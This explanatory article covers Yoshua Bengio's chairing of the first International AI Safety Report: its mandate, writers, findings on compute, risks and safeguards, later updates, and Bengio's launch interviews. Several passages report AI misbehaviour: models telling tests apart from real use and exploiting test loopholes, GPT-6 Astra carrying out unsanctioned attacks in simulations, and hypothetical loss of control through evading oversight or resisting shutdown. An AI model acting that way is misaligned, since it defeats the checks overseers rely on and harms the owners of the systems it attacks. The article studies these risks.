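# Yoshua Bengio and the launch of the first International AI Safety Report, January–February 2025

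## How the report was commissioned, written and published

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks and includes the models behind chatbots. It covers what this AI can do, the harm it may cause, and methods for reducing that harm. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers in Paris. The summit was the third in a series, after Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024.

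Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder and scientific director of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. He has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

The International AI Safety Report contains no policy recommendations, because the governments that commissioned it ruled them out before Bengio appointed any writers. Bengio has firm views of his own on what governments should do about AI, and while presenting the report he spent much of the two weeks after publication explaining them to journalists, scientists and officials.

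### The Bletchley mandate

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, proposed the report in his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), a week before the Bletchley summit. He argued that countries could not work together on the risks of AI without a shared understanding of them, and that this understanding would have to keep up with a fast-changing technology. He modelled the proposal on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments. The countries and organisations at the summit would nominate a global panel of experts to publish a report on the state of AI science.

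They agreed to something close to that. In a statement of 2 November 2023, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries at Bletchley Park undertook to support an independent international report on "frontier AI", the most advanced models of the time. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair it and promised him a secretariat. Two limits were there from the beginning. Bengio's team would summarise existing research and produce none of its own, and it would make no policy or regulatory recommendations, although the whole point was to help people who make policy. (The statement lists 29 countries and the European Union. New Zealand nominated a panel member later, hence the 30 countries in most accounts.)

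The statement gives no reason for the second limit. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, offer a plausible one: an assessment that prescribes solutions puts its scientific credibility at risk and gets caught up in international politics. That danger was a real one, since the sponsors included both the United States and China. Bengio treated the rule as part of the job, writing in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, on his website, that the interim edition made no policy recommendations, "as requested".

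### Where the likeness to the climate panel ends

Governments approve only the summaries of the climate panel's reports line by line. The IPCC (2024) distinguishes three levels of endorsement. Governments "approve" each Summary for Policymakers after discussing every line with the scientists who drafted the report. They "adopt" a Synthesis Report, which draws several assessments together, section by section. They "accept" the long underlying report without discussing individual lines, which means they agree that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced.

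Governments did none of this for the AI report, not even for its executive summary. Under the rules of procedure in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), published on 1 February, the chair had the final decision on the scope, the writers and the content, down to the wording. A government could nominate an adviser, who could comment.

According to Pouget and colleagues, the climate panel needs the agreement of 195 member states and typically takes five to seven years to complete an assessment. The negotiation gives governments a stake in the findings, but it can also weaken them, and critics have accused the panel of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. Bengio's team delivered an interim report in about six months and the full report in just under fifteen, but no government had endorsed any of it. Pouget and colleagues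 proposed keeping the two models separate, with a slow, broad United Nations report that deeply involved member states and a fast annual report on advanced AI led by independent scientists.

Launch coverage blurred the difference between backing the report's production and endorsing its contents. The highlights above AP's *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks* described 30 countries, including the US and China, as backing the report, when they had backed its production.

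### The chair, the writers and the advisers

Bengio appointed a writing group to draft the text and a group of senior advisers to guide the drafting. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of the Expert Advisory Panel, whose membership Bengio did not control. The secretariat collected the panel's comments and coordinated the resulting edits. It was based in the AI Safety Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced AI models and is now called the AI Security Institute.

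Under the rules, the panel, chaired by Bengio, was to meet at least twice while a report was in progress and give feedback on drafts. When members disagreed, Bengio and the secretariat had to try to reach consensus, and if they failed, Bengio decided. The panel then received a near-final version, and any member who still objected could have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that the independent experts, led by the chair, "collectively had full discretion" over the content. "Independent" here means that no government or company could dictate the text, even though many panel members were serving officials. The membership list in the July 2025 version of the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice includes France's national coordinator for AI, a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce and the director general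 for foreign relations at a Turkish ministry. Japan's member was an executive at Sony.

Accounts also differ on who set the report's procedures. Pouget and colleagues criticise the UK for setting them unilaterally and giving the chair full editorial control. The UK government's publication page, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), describes them as agreed by the chair and the panel. Both accounts may be accurate. The UK government announced the guiding principles and the panel's membership in the same press release in February 2024, which suggests that the panel agreed to rules it had little part in writing.

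The interim report carries a disclaimer that its text does not represent the views of the chair, any other individual contributor or any government that supported the work. As chair, Bengio had the final say on every sentence, but formally none of them expressed his own opinion. This arrangement is workable if the task is to set down what researchers have found and where they disagree, and it left Bengio free to speak for himself elsewhere.

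### From the interim report to the full one

Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim report, which came out on 17 May 2024. Bengio delivered it at the Seoul summit five days later. The UK government said in the accompanying press release, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, that the aim was to give policymakers a single source of information.

One panel member, Ciarán Seoighe, whom Ireland had nominated, used the right to dissent. He found the report's general tone too negative, and worried that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did and that the report would then carry less weight with policymakers. He also asked that later editions cover human rights assessments and the range of regulatory approaches to societal risks. The mandate excluded policy recommendations, and a survey of regulatory options would have come close to that limit without necessarily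 crossing it.

Bengio (2024) explained in a closing note to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that his team had deliberately not invited AI companies to comment at this stage, to avoid conflicts of interest. But because companies were driving the advances in capability and doing a good deal of the research on risk, which the report cited anyway, he invited them and civil society organisations to submit evidence for the full edition. That edition lists staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu among its outside reviewers, but none from OpenAI.

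Reviewers' comments gave industry and governments influence over the report's content, but not control. The UK government's publication page therefore goes too far in claiming "No industry or government influence over the content". The same page describes valuable input from industry leaders, which the chair and writers took up where they saw a need. In the introduction to the full report, the writers credit feedback from companies and policymakers, among others, with having strongly informed their work. Yi Zeng, the panel member from China, said in a statement published by the UK government that he was glad to see his major suggestions in the interim text.

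The team grew between the two editions. Counting the scientific lead and the lead writer, the drafters went from 17 to 30, and the senior advisers from 26 to 32. The full report's list of contributors comes to 96 people:

| Role | Number |
|---|---|
| Chair | 1 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 33 |
| Scientific lead and lead writer | 2 |
| Other members of the writing group | 28 |
| Senior advisers | 32 |

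The report's introduction and Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) also give the figure of 96. The report's abstract and the British announcements give 100, which is probably rounded, since the list doesn't contain four more names. A more important error is that both Mila and the British press release describe all of the experts as nominees of the 30 countries and the international organisations, when only the 33 panel members were. This makes the report seem far more intergovernmental than it was.

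### What counted as AI, and what counted as evidence

The mandate was for a report on frontier AI. Bengio, who had the final say on scope, settled on general-purpose AI systems at least as capable as the most advanced at the time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The report counts a model as general-purpose if it can do, or can be adapted to do, a variety of tasks, so a model that handles only text can qualify. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, can also qualify because the tasks within structural biology differ enough from one another. The report excludes autonomous weapons and "narrow" AI, which performs one task or a few similar ones. Pouget and colleagues point out that this leaves out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already have large effects on societies. The report also doesn't cover the benefits of general-purpose AI.

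The writers considered evidence published before 5 December 2024, about eight weeks before the launch. That gap is short for an official report, but AI developers announced enough in those weeks for Bengio to add a separate "Chair's update" at the front.

Much of the important research on AI never goes through peer review, or does so long after everyone in the field has read it. The rules of February 2024 accordingly allowed other sources, provided they were of high quality. In their introduction to the *International AI Safety Report*, the writers list the signs of quality they looked for:

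- an original contribution that moves the field forward
- thorough and accurate use of earlier literature
- a fair hearing for possible objections
- a clear account of the methods, with some criticism of the choice of methods
- openness about the limits of those methods
- influence among scientists

The report does not specify how many of these indicators a source must show. The last is the weakest, since an influential paper can be wrong. The interim report gave readers some help in judging sources for themselves by using an asterisk in the reference list to mark any work published by an AI company and any preprint with at least half of its authors working at one.

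Unpublished evidence is a harder problem. Pouget and colleagues noted that the process for the interim report had no way to take in classified or proprietary data. The companies that build advanced models hold much of the newest information about them, so even a careful synthesis of the public literature will lag behind what those companies know.

### The launch

Publication of the second version was planned for the last quarter of 2024 but slipped to 29 January 2025, still in time for the Paris summit. By then the UK had changed governments, and the minister in charge was Peter Kyle of the Labour Party.

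The UK government's launch-day press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, called the report "the global handbook on AI safety", although the report contains no instructions. Further down, the release describes the purpose more modestly, and closer to the mandate, as giving policymakers a scientific basis for their decisions and informing the talks in Paris. The government also committed to keep running the secretariat until the report had a suitable long-term home, with Bengio as chair for 2025. He was still chair when the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), appeared in February 2026 under the same rule of full discretion.

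Kyle emphasised growth. In his letter sending the report to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, he began with the government's new plan to use AI to raise living standards, then presented safety as a way to build public trust (Kyle, 2025). In the press release, his French counterpart, Clara Chappaz, similarly called safety a foundation for trust and adoption.

In a joint foreword to the report, the two ministers declared that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety". They most likely meant what Chappaz had said in the press release, that people will not take up AI unless they trust it. This is an argument for safety as a way to get more AI into use. The writers had not made that argument, having left both the benefits of AI and the choice of policy to others. As a forecast, the ministers' statement was already wrong. The writers note in their introduction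 that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and people were adopting such systems even though the writers found that every existing method for making them safe has limits. As a commitment about what the two governments would allow, the statement would have been a drastic policy at the front of a report whose writers were not permitted to suggest any.

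## What the report found about capabilities, risks and safeguards

The report's findings on capabilities, risks and safeguards describe the field as of January 2025, and some soon became outdated. Bengio's team brought them up to date with two short Key Updates, one on capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards in November 2025, and then with the second edition in February 2026.

### Training compute

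Developers had improved their models mainly by "scaling", or training them with more computing power and more data. The *International AI Safety Report* estimated that the computing power used to train the most advanced models was growing about fourfold a year and the training data about 2.5-fold. Chips were improving only about 1.3-fold a year, so most of the growth in computing power came from companies buying more chips.

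The International AI Safety Report projected that if training compute kept growing fourfold a year, doubling every six months, developers would be training some models with roughly 100 times the compute of 2023's largest by the end of 2026, and 10,000 times by 2030. At that rate, compute grows 100-fold in about three years and four months. Counting from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, it reaches 100 times in the middle of 2026 and 10,000 times in late 2029.

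The International AI Safety Report also estimated, with more uncertainty, that better algorithms were reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of three each year, or 27 over three years. Combined with the growth in training compute, this means a model trained at the end of 2026 would match one trained with 2,700 times GPT-4's compute using 2023 methods.

The International AI Safety Report said growth at this pace was probably feasible until 2030, though by then the largest training runs would need 1 to 5 gigawatts of power and developers might have used up the text people have put on the internet. It predicted that shortages of data, chips, money or electricity would slow growth after 2030.

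It is now the end of 2026, but outsiders can't properly check the first projection because companies mostly keep their training compute secret. The usual outside estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so 100 times as much would be about 2 × 10²⁷. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations, under five times the estimate for GPT-4. Some of those models were among the most capable in the world when they were released.

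Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more compute, as another user pointed out in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Outside guesses for Mythos go as high as about 10²⁷ floating-point operations, or fifty times GPT-4, although Kaplan warns that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. His figures also don't cover other developers, and the projection required only one developer to reach 100 times, so it may have come true somewhere. It was still a less useful guide to how capable models would become than it looked, because several of the best models of 2026 used far less compute.

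Algorithms explain much of the difference. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits them with most of the recent growth in capabilities, though he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the yearly gain in efficiency at about sixfold, twice the report's figure. Over three years, that compounds to a 216-fold gain rather than a 27-fold one. Developers also moved their effort to the stages after initial training. According to an analysis on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on these later stages and used a smaller model.

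### Inference scaling and the note on o3

Experts disagreed about what more compute would achieve. Researchers had found "scaling laws", which predict how much better a model will get at guessing the next word as its compute and data grow. These laws had held over million-fold increases, but they are observed patterns that may not continue, and they do not predict when a model will acquire a particular skill. Some experts expected scaling, along with refinements of existing methods, to produce AI that matched people at most cognitive tasks. Others argued that the models relied partly on memorised patterns and lacked common sense and a grasp of cause and effect, and that more compute would not fix this. The International AI Safety Report concluded that the evidence was compatible with slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress in the coming months and years, a range too wide to give governments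 much help with planning.

A new development, inference scaling, had already begun to favour the faster paths. It means that a trained model uses more computation on a given problem, for instance by writing out a long "chain of thought" that breaks the problem into steps and tries different approaches. The report illustrates the effect with GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions that people without a doctorate in the subject can't reliably answer even with internet access. GPT-4 scored 33% in June 2023, slightly better than guessing, and GPT-4o scored 49% in May 2024. Four months later o1-preview, an OpenAI model that wrote long chains of thought, scored 70%, level with experts who had doctorates in the subject. Such gains require large increases in computation, because performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the computation used. If ten times the computation brings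 a certain improvement, twice that improvement takes a hundred times the original amount.

After the writers had stopped taking in evidence, OpenAI announced test results for a successor, o3, and Bengio devoted his late note to them. o3 outperformed many human experts on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning, and it made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had thought out of reach. He took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or accelerate. He also mentioned R1, released that January by the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that researchers were reducing the cost of inference scaling.

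Nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how o3 performed on open-ended work, and Bengio wrote in the note that there was no information to confirm or rule out major new risks. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since his colleagues assessed its risks. He told scientists that evidence on the safety of such models was an urgent research priority, but made no firmer recommendation.

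His reading of the trend has held up well. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index, found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score climbed 14 points a year, while non-reasoning models gained only 6. Inference scaling may not explain all of the faster growth, because in a separate analysis Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, months before those models came out. The tests in Bengio's note have since become too easy for the newest models. In 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the abstract reasoning test.

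So progress was not slow. The October 2025 Key Update had already attributed much of that year's progress to new training methods and inference scaling, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) agreed in the second edition. But they kept a similarly wide range of possibilities for the years to 2030. Progress could level off for lack of data or energy, continue as before, or speed up dramatically if AI began to accelerate AI research.

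### Established harms and emerging risks

The writers sorted risks by their source. Malicious use covers people who set out to do harm with AI. Malfunctions are harms that nobody intended. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across a society, and no single model need be at fault. Within each category they separated harms that were already well established from risks for which evidence was still emerging:

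| Category | Well established in January 2025 | Evidence still emerging |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Scams, fake intimate images, child sexual abuse material | AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable answers, biased outputs | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Privacy violations | Large-scale effects on jobs |

"Well established" means that these harms occur, but gives little indication of how often. Reports of harm from fake content were common, but there were no reliable statistics, partly because banks are reluctant to admit that fraudsters have fooled them and victims of fake sexual images may keep quiet out of embarrassment. The International AI Safety Report also listed privacy violations as established, though researchers had found no evidence that they were widespread.

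The emerging systemic risks were even harder to measure. General-purpose AI might automate a very wide range of tasks, but many economists expected new jobs and higher demand elsewhere to offset some or all of the job losses. The International AI Safety Report also described the risk of depending on a few suppliers. If hospitals and banks relied on the same few systems, one bug could disrupt them all at once. Other sections covered copyright, the environment and the concentration of AI research in a few Western countries and China.

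Much of this is missing from the second edition. Bengio and his new lead writers narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most advanced capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues explain that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a new United Nations scientific panel can cover the broader concerns. Pouget and colleagues had proposed a similar division of labour in 2024. The drawback is that bias and privacy violations were among the harms with the firmest evidence. The 2026 edition omits them because of its narrower scope, not because it found that they had declined.

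### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

In January 2025, general-purpose AI could carry out low- and medium-complexity cybersecurity tasks. Researchers had built systems that found and exploited some weaknesses on their own and, with human help, discovered a previously unknown vulnerability in widely used software. The writers judged that these abilities were advancing significantly, but they could not tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

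The report's findings on cyber capabilities have become outdated faster than any other part. The AI Security Institute measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete by how long a human expert would need to do them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then improved faster than that too.

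In December 2026 the institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, although its designers had not planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the median cost of a successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra at $168.

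The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were fighting back, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a serious danger to real systems but no successful attack on fully hardened targets. Even with those reservations, a description of AI as competent at low- and medium-complexity tasks is obsolete. The writers' other question, about the balance between attack and defence, is still open because this kind of test measures only the attacker.

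The evidence on biological weapons was more indirect. In one set of experiments, a general-purpose AI system produced plans for making such weapons that were sometimes better than those of human experts with internet access. In response, one major AI company raised its assessment of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". The International AI Safety Report added that carrying out such a plan would still require substantial resources and expertise, and that much of the relevant research is classified.

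Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making a weapon. The tests did not show that the models would give such help, and the companies acted without evidence that any novice had come close to making a weapon.

### Loss of control

The report defines loss of control as a hypothetical scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It found broad consensus that AI at the time lacked the capabilities for this. Experts disagreed about whether it would happen within the next several years. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because the outcome could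 be so severe.

The consensus concerned what models could do in January 2025, and even then researchers were seeing modest advances in the abilities that such scenarios usually require. These include using computers autonomously, gaining unauthorised access to systems and finding ways to evade human oversight. The Zero Energy results show how much models have improved at gaining unauthorised access. In September 2026 AISI also reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks are far from an AI system that nobody can stop, but they are relevant to whether a model would misuse its abilities, which tests of ability alone do not measure. Bengio's own view of this risk, which he gave in interviews, was considerably more pessimistic than the report's.

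### Open-weight models and marginal risk

The way a developer releases a model affects how much harm it can do. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. This helps researchers study the model and find its flaws, and it lets people who could never afford to train one build on it. But the developer can't monitor what people do with their copies, send a safety update to every copy, or take the copies back.

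The International AI Safety Report reported a new high-level consensus that the danger of releasing an open-weight model should be judged by its marginal risk, the amount that the release adds to the risk from existing alternatives, such as closed models and other technologies. For example, releasing a model that can explain how to write a convincing scam email adds very little risk if a free chatbot already does so, but it may add a lot if every existing chatbot refuses and the refusals work.

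The measure has a weakness when developers release models in quick succession. Each model can add little risk to the one before it while the total risk climbs, so the result depends on the starting point used for comparison. The lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones also matters, because safeguards on a closed model can keep a dangerous ability from becoming widely available only until open-weight models catch up. In 2025 tests, AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks. Its later measurements showed a shorter lag but did not settle whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps in closed models' cyber abilities. Whether to release models openly or restrict them became one of the main disputes in Paris, and the report offers a way to frame it without taking a side.

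### Why tests gave weak assurance

Developers and governments assessed models mainly through what the report calls "spot checks", which test how a model behaves in a set of specific situations. The same system may give medical advice, look for flaws in computer code and generate photographs, so no list of tests can cover everything people will do with it. A model that fails a test may also succeed with better instructions or additional software, so it is very hard to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Outside evaluators often had too little time, and too little access to the models and their training data, to test them more thoroughly.

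In principle, researchers could look inside the model instead, but its developers largely do not understand its inner workings. Its behaviour comes from training on huge amounts of data, rather than from instructions written line by line as in an ordinary program. Interpretability research, which tries to explain why a model produces a given output, had made some progress by January 2025 but remained severely limited.

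Training models to behave safely also had limits. In adversarial training, developers expose a model to inputs designed to make it misbehave so that it learns to resist them, but attackers could still find new ones with low to moderate effort. Training on human feedback may teach a model to make its errors on difficult questions harder to spot, because people reward answers that look right to them. The International AI Safety Report concluded that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs, and that AI lacked quantitative risk estimates comparable to those in other safety-critical fields.

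The problem with spot checks has since worsened. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. A tester who sees good behaviour must now ask whether the model would behave the same way outside the test. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models. Most such measures were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun turning some into law. The November 2025 Key Update had described the growth of these frameworks and reported that skilled attackers could still get past safeguards.

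### The evidence dilemma

The report's best-known idea is the "evidence dilemma" that this uncertainty creates for policymakers. If they act early, on weak evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared for the harm or unable to prevent it.

The International AI Safety Report gives the example of students using AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. A school that waited for proof before changing its exams would have got it at about the time cheating became widespread. That delay would do limited harm, because the school could change its exams the following year. The same delay would matter much more with a biological weapon or an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.

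The International AI Safety Report describes two ways to ease the dilemma. A company or government can decide in advance what measures it will take if a particular warning sign appears, so that it doesn't have to start debating them then. It can also require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Both approaches depend on tests, so they share the weaknesses of spot checks.

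The second edition keeps the dilemma but warns more sharply that acting early can entrench measures that do not work. Cyber offence has since become a real example of the dilemma. Less than two years passed between the report's assessment of low- and medium-complexity skills and the Zero Energy results, which is little time to pass a law and bring it into force. That is a reason to prepare early for cyberattacks, but it doesn't show which preparations would work or whether other risks will develop as fast.

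The International AI Safety Report left policymakers to decide how much caution a risk deserves when the evidence for it is ambiguous. Evidence alone can't settle that, because the answer depends on how much worse one thinks it is to be unprepared than to take precautions that prove unnecessary. Bengio had a definite opinion, which he gave under his own name.

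## What Bengio said in interviews and talks

In the two weeks after publication, Bengio gave at least two interviews to British news outlets and four talks in and around Paris. He mostly argued that companies are racing to build more capable AI, that the race makes them neglect safety, and that they will keep neglecting it until governments step in. The report gives some support to the first two claims and takes no position on the third.

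### The race

Bengio spoke to the Guardian in English for the launch. DeepSeek had released its R1 model earlier that month, and he said the Chinese company's progress would mean a closer race, which was bad for safety. His reasoning is that how much a developer tests depends on how far ahead it thinks it is. For example, if testing a new model properly takes three months, a company with a year's lead can do the testing and still release first, but a company with a month's lead would lose its place, so it has a reason to test less. The argument assumes, plausibly, that being first is valuable and that careful work takes time. It also assumes that a careless release does the company little harm, a point Bengio returned to on 11 February.

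The International AI Safety Report contains a milder version of this claim. It says that competitive pressure may lead companies to put less time and money into managing risks, and may make governments reluctant to act. Bengio's late note to the report discussed R1 only as a step towards cheaper inference scaling and did not mention a race. The note also opens the French edition of the executive summary, *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (Bengio, 2025).

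A week later, in London to receive the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, he put the point more strongly. In a Sky News interview published on 5 February, he said that military and economic races lead to "cutting corners on ethics, cutting corners on responsibility and on safety", and that this was "unavoidable". He added that people with products to sell don't want to talk about the risks (Clarke, 2025, *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'*).

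"Unavoidable" is a stronger claim than the report makes, and probably too strong. Some companies added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 while competing in a crowded market, so a close race evidently doesn't eliminate all caution. They might have done more with less competition, as Bengio's argument implies.

The headline's "superintelligence" is also stronger than Bengio's quoted statement that AI systems were "becoming superhuman in some dimensions". He described o3 in similar terms in his note.

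Clarke also interviewed Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who shared the prize. LeCun considered it a delusion to think that large language models were intelligent, and said no machine understood the physical world nearly as well as a house cat. He still expected AI to have some aspects of human-level intelligence within three to five years, so he and Bengio disagreed less about the pace of progress than about the danger. LeCun also drew a different lesson from DeepSeek, which was that nobody could dominate AI for long. The British science minister, Patrick Vallance, also expected many companies to compete and thought it unlikely that one would dominate.

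More competitors make an AI monopoly less likely, but on Bengio's reasoning they also create a problem, because more companies will have narrow leads. In *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with Transformer from around the time of the second edition, he said he worries about monopolies too, so he can't simply wish for one careful company to pull far ahead. If both concentration and close competition are dangerous, the market will not produce a safe outcome by itself, which helps explain why he kept turning to governments.

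### "Within 10 years"

Bengio presented the report at the École normale supérieure in Paris on Thursday 6 February. The news agency AFP covered the talk in an English dispatch, which the Malaysian newspaper The Sun published. The Kenyan newspaper The Standard ran the same dispatch the next day under the title *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025).

According to AFP, Bengio began with widely acknowledged risks, such as fake and misleading content, then turned to biological attacks and cyberattacks, and finally to loss of control. He called for heavier international regulation and more safety research, which he said received "a tiny fraction" of the investment in AI. "Without government intervention, I don't know how we're going to get through this," he said. He was most scared by "the possibility that humanity could disappear within 10 years".

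Bengio was describing a possibility and gave no probability for it. AFP does not specify which language he was speaking, but a professor from Montreal addressing a Paris university may well have spoken French. In that case the English is AFP's translation, and a phrase like "within 10 years" could translate something less precise.

The International AI Safety Report discusses the same possibility in a much less alarmed tone. Its section on loss of control notes that some experts take outcomes as severe as human extinction seriously, but it neither adopts nor rejects that view. According to the key findings in the French summary, experts disagree widely about the timing of emerging risks, including loss of control. Some expect these risks to materialise only decades from now, while others think AI could harm society as a whole within the next few years. Ten years falls inside that range, but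 harm to society as a whole is a much weaker claim than extinction. The report therefore shows that some informed people take Bengio's fear seriously, but it does not support that fear as a forecast.

Bengio also told the audience that he didn't know why more people failed to realise the danger. He may have meant the general public. If he meant other scientists, the remark would conflict with the report, in which experts who expect slow progress have seen the same evidence but interpret it differently.

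Bengio also spoke in the talk of AI's "own will to survive", but the report's definition of loss of control does not depend on what an AI system wants. A system could resist being switched off because it can't finish its task once it is off, without wanting anything in the way a person wants to live. Someone who thinks machines cannot want things might therefore dismiss Bengio's phrase, but that objection would not apply to the report's definition.

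### Proof, evidence and signs

AFP quoted Bengio as saying that "proof is steadily appearing" of additional risks such as biological attacks and cyberattacks. One of the report's key findings is nearly the same sentence, but with "evidence" instead of "proof" in the English text. Translation may account for this difference too, since the French word *preuve* can mean either. The French translation of that finding uses *signes* ("signs"), which is weaker than both.

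"Evidence" is the most accurate word, at least for biology. "Proof" could suggest that attackers had already used AI to make such a weapon, which the report does not claim. The report relied on test results, and some other researchers were less worried. *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks* (Hemmadi, 2025), a launch-day article in the Canadian outlet The Logic, mentions a Cohere for AI literature review from a month earlier, which concluded that large language models posed no immediate biological risk.

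The translators also had to choose a word for "safety". French has *sûreté* and *sécurité*, which industries use differently. In civil aviation, *sécurité* means preventing accidents and *sûreté* means protecting against hijackers and bombs. In nuclear power, *sûreté* means preventing accidents. The title of the French summary follows the nuclear usage, *sûreté de l'IA*, but the header on its first page has *sécurité de l'IA avancée*. The header is probably a slip, because the translation of Bengio's note uses *sûreté* and *sécurité* side by side for "safety and security". A French reader wouldn't know from either word alone that the report covers both accidents and deliberate attacks.

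### Two conferences on 6 and 7 February

Bengio gave a keynote at the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a free two-day event that the OECD hosted at its Paris headquarters. The conference opened on the day of the École normale supérieure talk. ICT4Peace, which took part, summarises his subject as the scientific benefits of AI and the difficulty of reducing the risks from autonomous agents.

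According to an attendee's notes, SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), Bengio recalled that using ChatGPT for the first time made him realise AI could quickly get out of control without strict limits. AFP reported a similar recollection from the École normale supérieure. According to the notes, he therefore favoured "tool AI", tightly constrained systems that help people do things, over pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the broad abilities of a human.

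The International AI Safety Report says many companies are investing in AI agents, and expects more advanced agents to bring both new benefits and new risks. It doesn't discuss whether companies should stop. Bengio had already warned about agents at Davos in January, and he later proposed a non-agentic "Scientist AI" in the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025). Goldman (2026) reports that this line of research improved his outlook "by a big margin".

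The other conference, the scientific part of the AI Action Summit, took place at the École Polytechnique, south of Paris. The programme, Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *AI, Science and Society*, lists Bengio as a plenary speaker on the afternoon of 7 February. The fullest account of his talk is an article by Alfonso Mateos Vicente, a master's student there, which the Chinese blog 科技世代千高原 reposted as *人工智能行动峰会巴黎理工分会场* ("AI Action Summit, Paris Polytechnique session").

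By this account, Bengio centered the talk on the report's three categories of risk and on inference scaling, then called for regulation based on science rather than fear or speculation. In a later panel discussion, he dismissed the idea that AI agents are simply tools as wishful thinking. This is compatible with his preference for tool AI, because he was objecting to companies building agents and calling them tools.

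The account is a weak source for anything more precise. For example, it describes the gains from inference scaling as marginal, whereas Bengio treats them as a major advance in his own note. But the outline is believable and matches what he did elsewhere that week, when he began with the report's findings and went on to policies that the report does not recommend.

The organisers' recap, *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (Institut Polytechnique de Paris, 2025), does not mention Bengio's talk. It reports a consensus that AGI did not yet exist and might never do so "in its classical definition". Bengio seems unlikely to have shared this consensus, since he had argued against the pursuit of AGI that same week. The International AI Safety Report had found experts divided on whether AI would reach that level, and a two-day conference with 94 speakers is unlikely to have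 settled the question.

### Liability

On 11 February, the second day of the summit, Bengio spoke at a conference that the French think tank Renaissance Numérique held with Microsoft and the association Impact AI. *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety* (Van de Blankevoort, 2025) quotes him in English on the limits of his mandate: the safety report "doesn't make any recommendations, it doesn't give out any priority".

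The first half of that is correct if "recommendations" means policies. The second half isn't quite right, because Bengio set an urgent priority for research in his own note, though not for policy.

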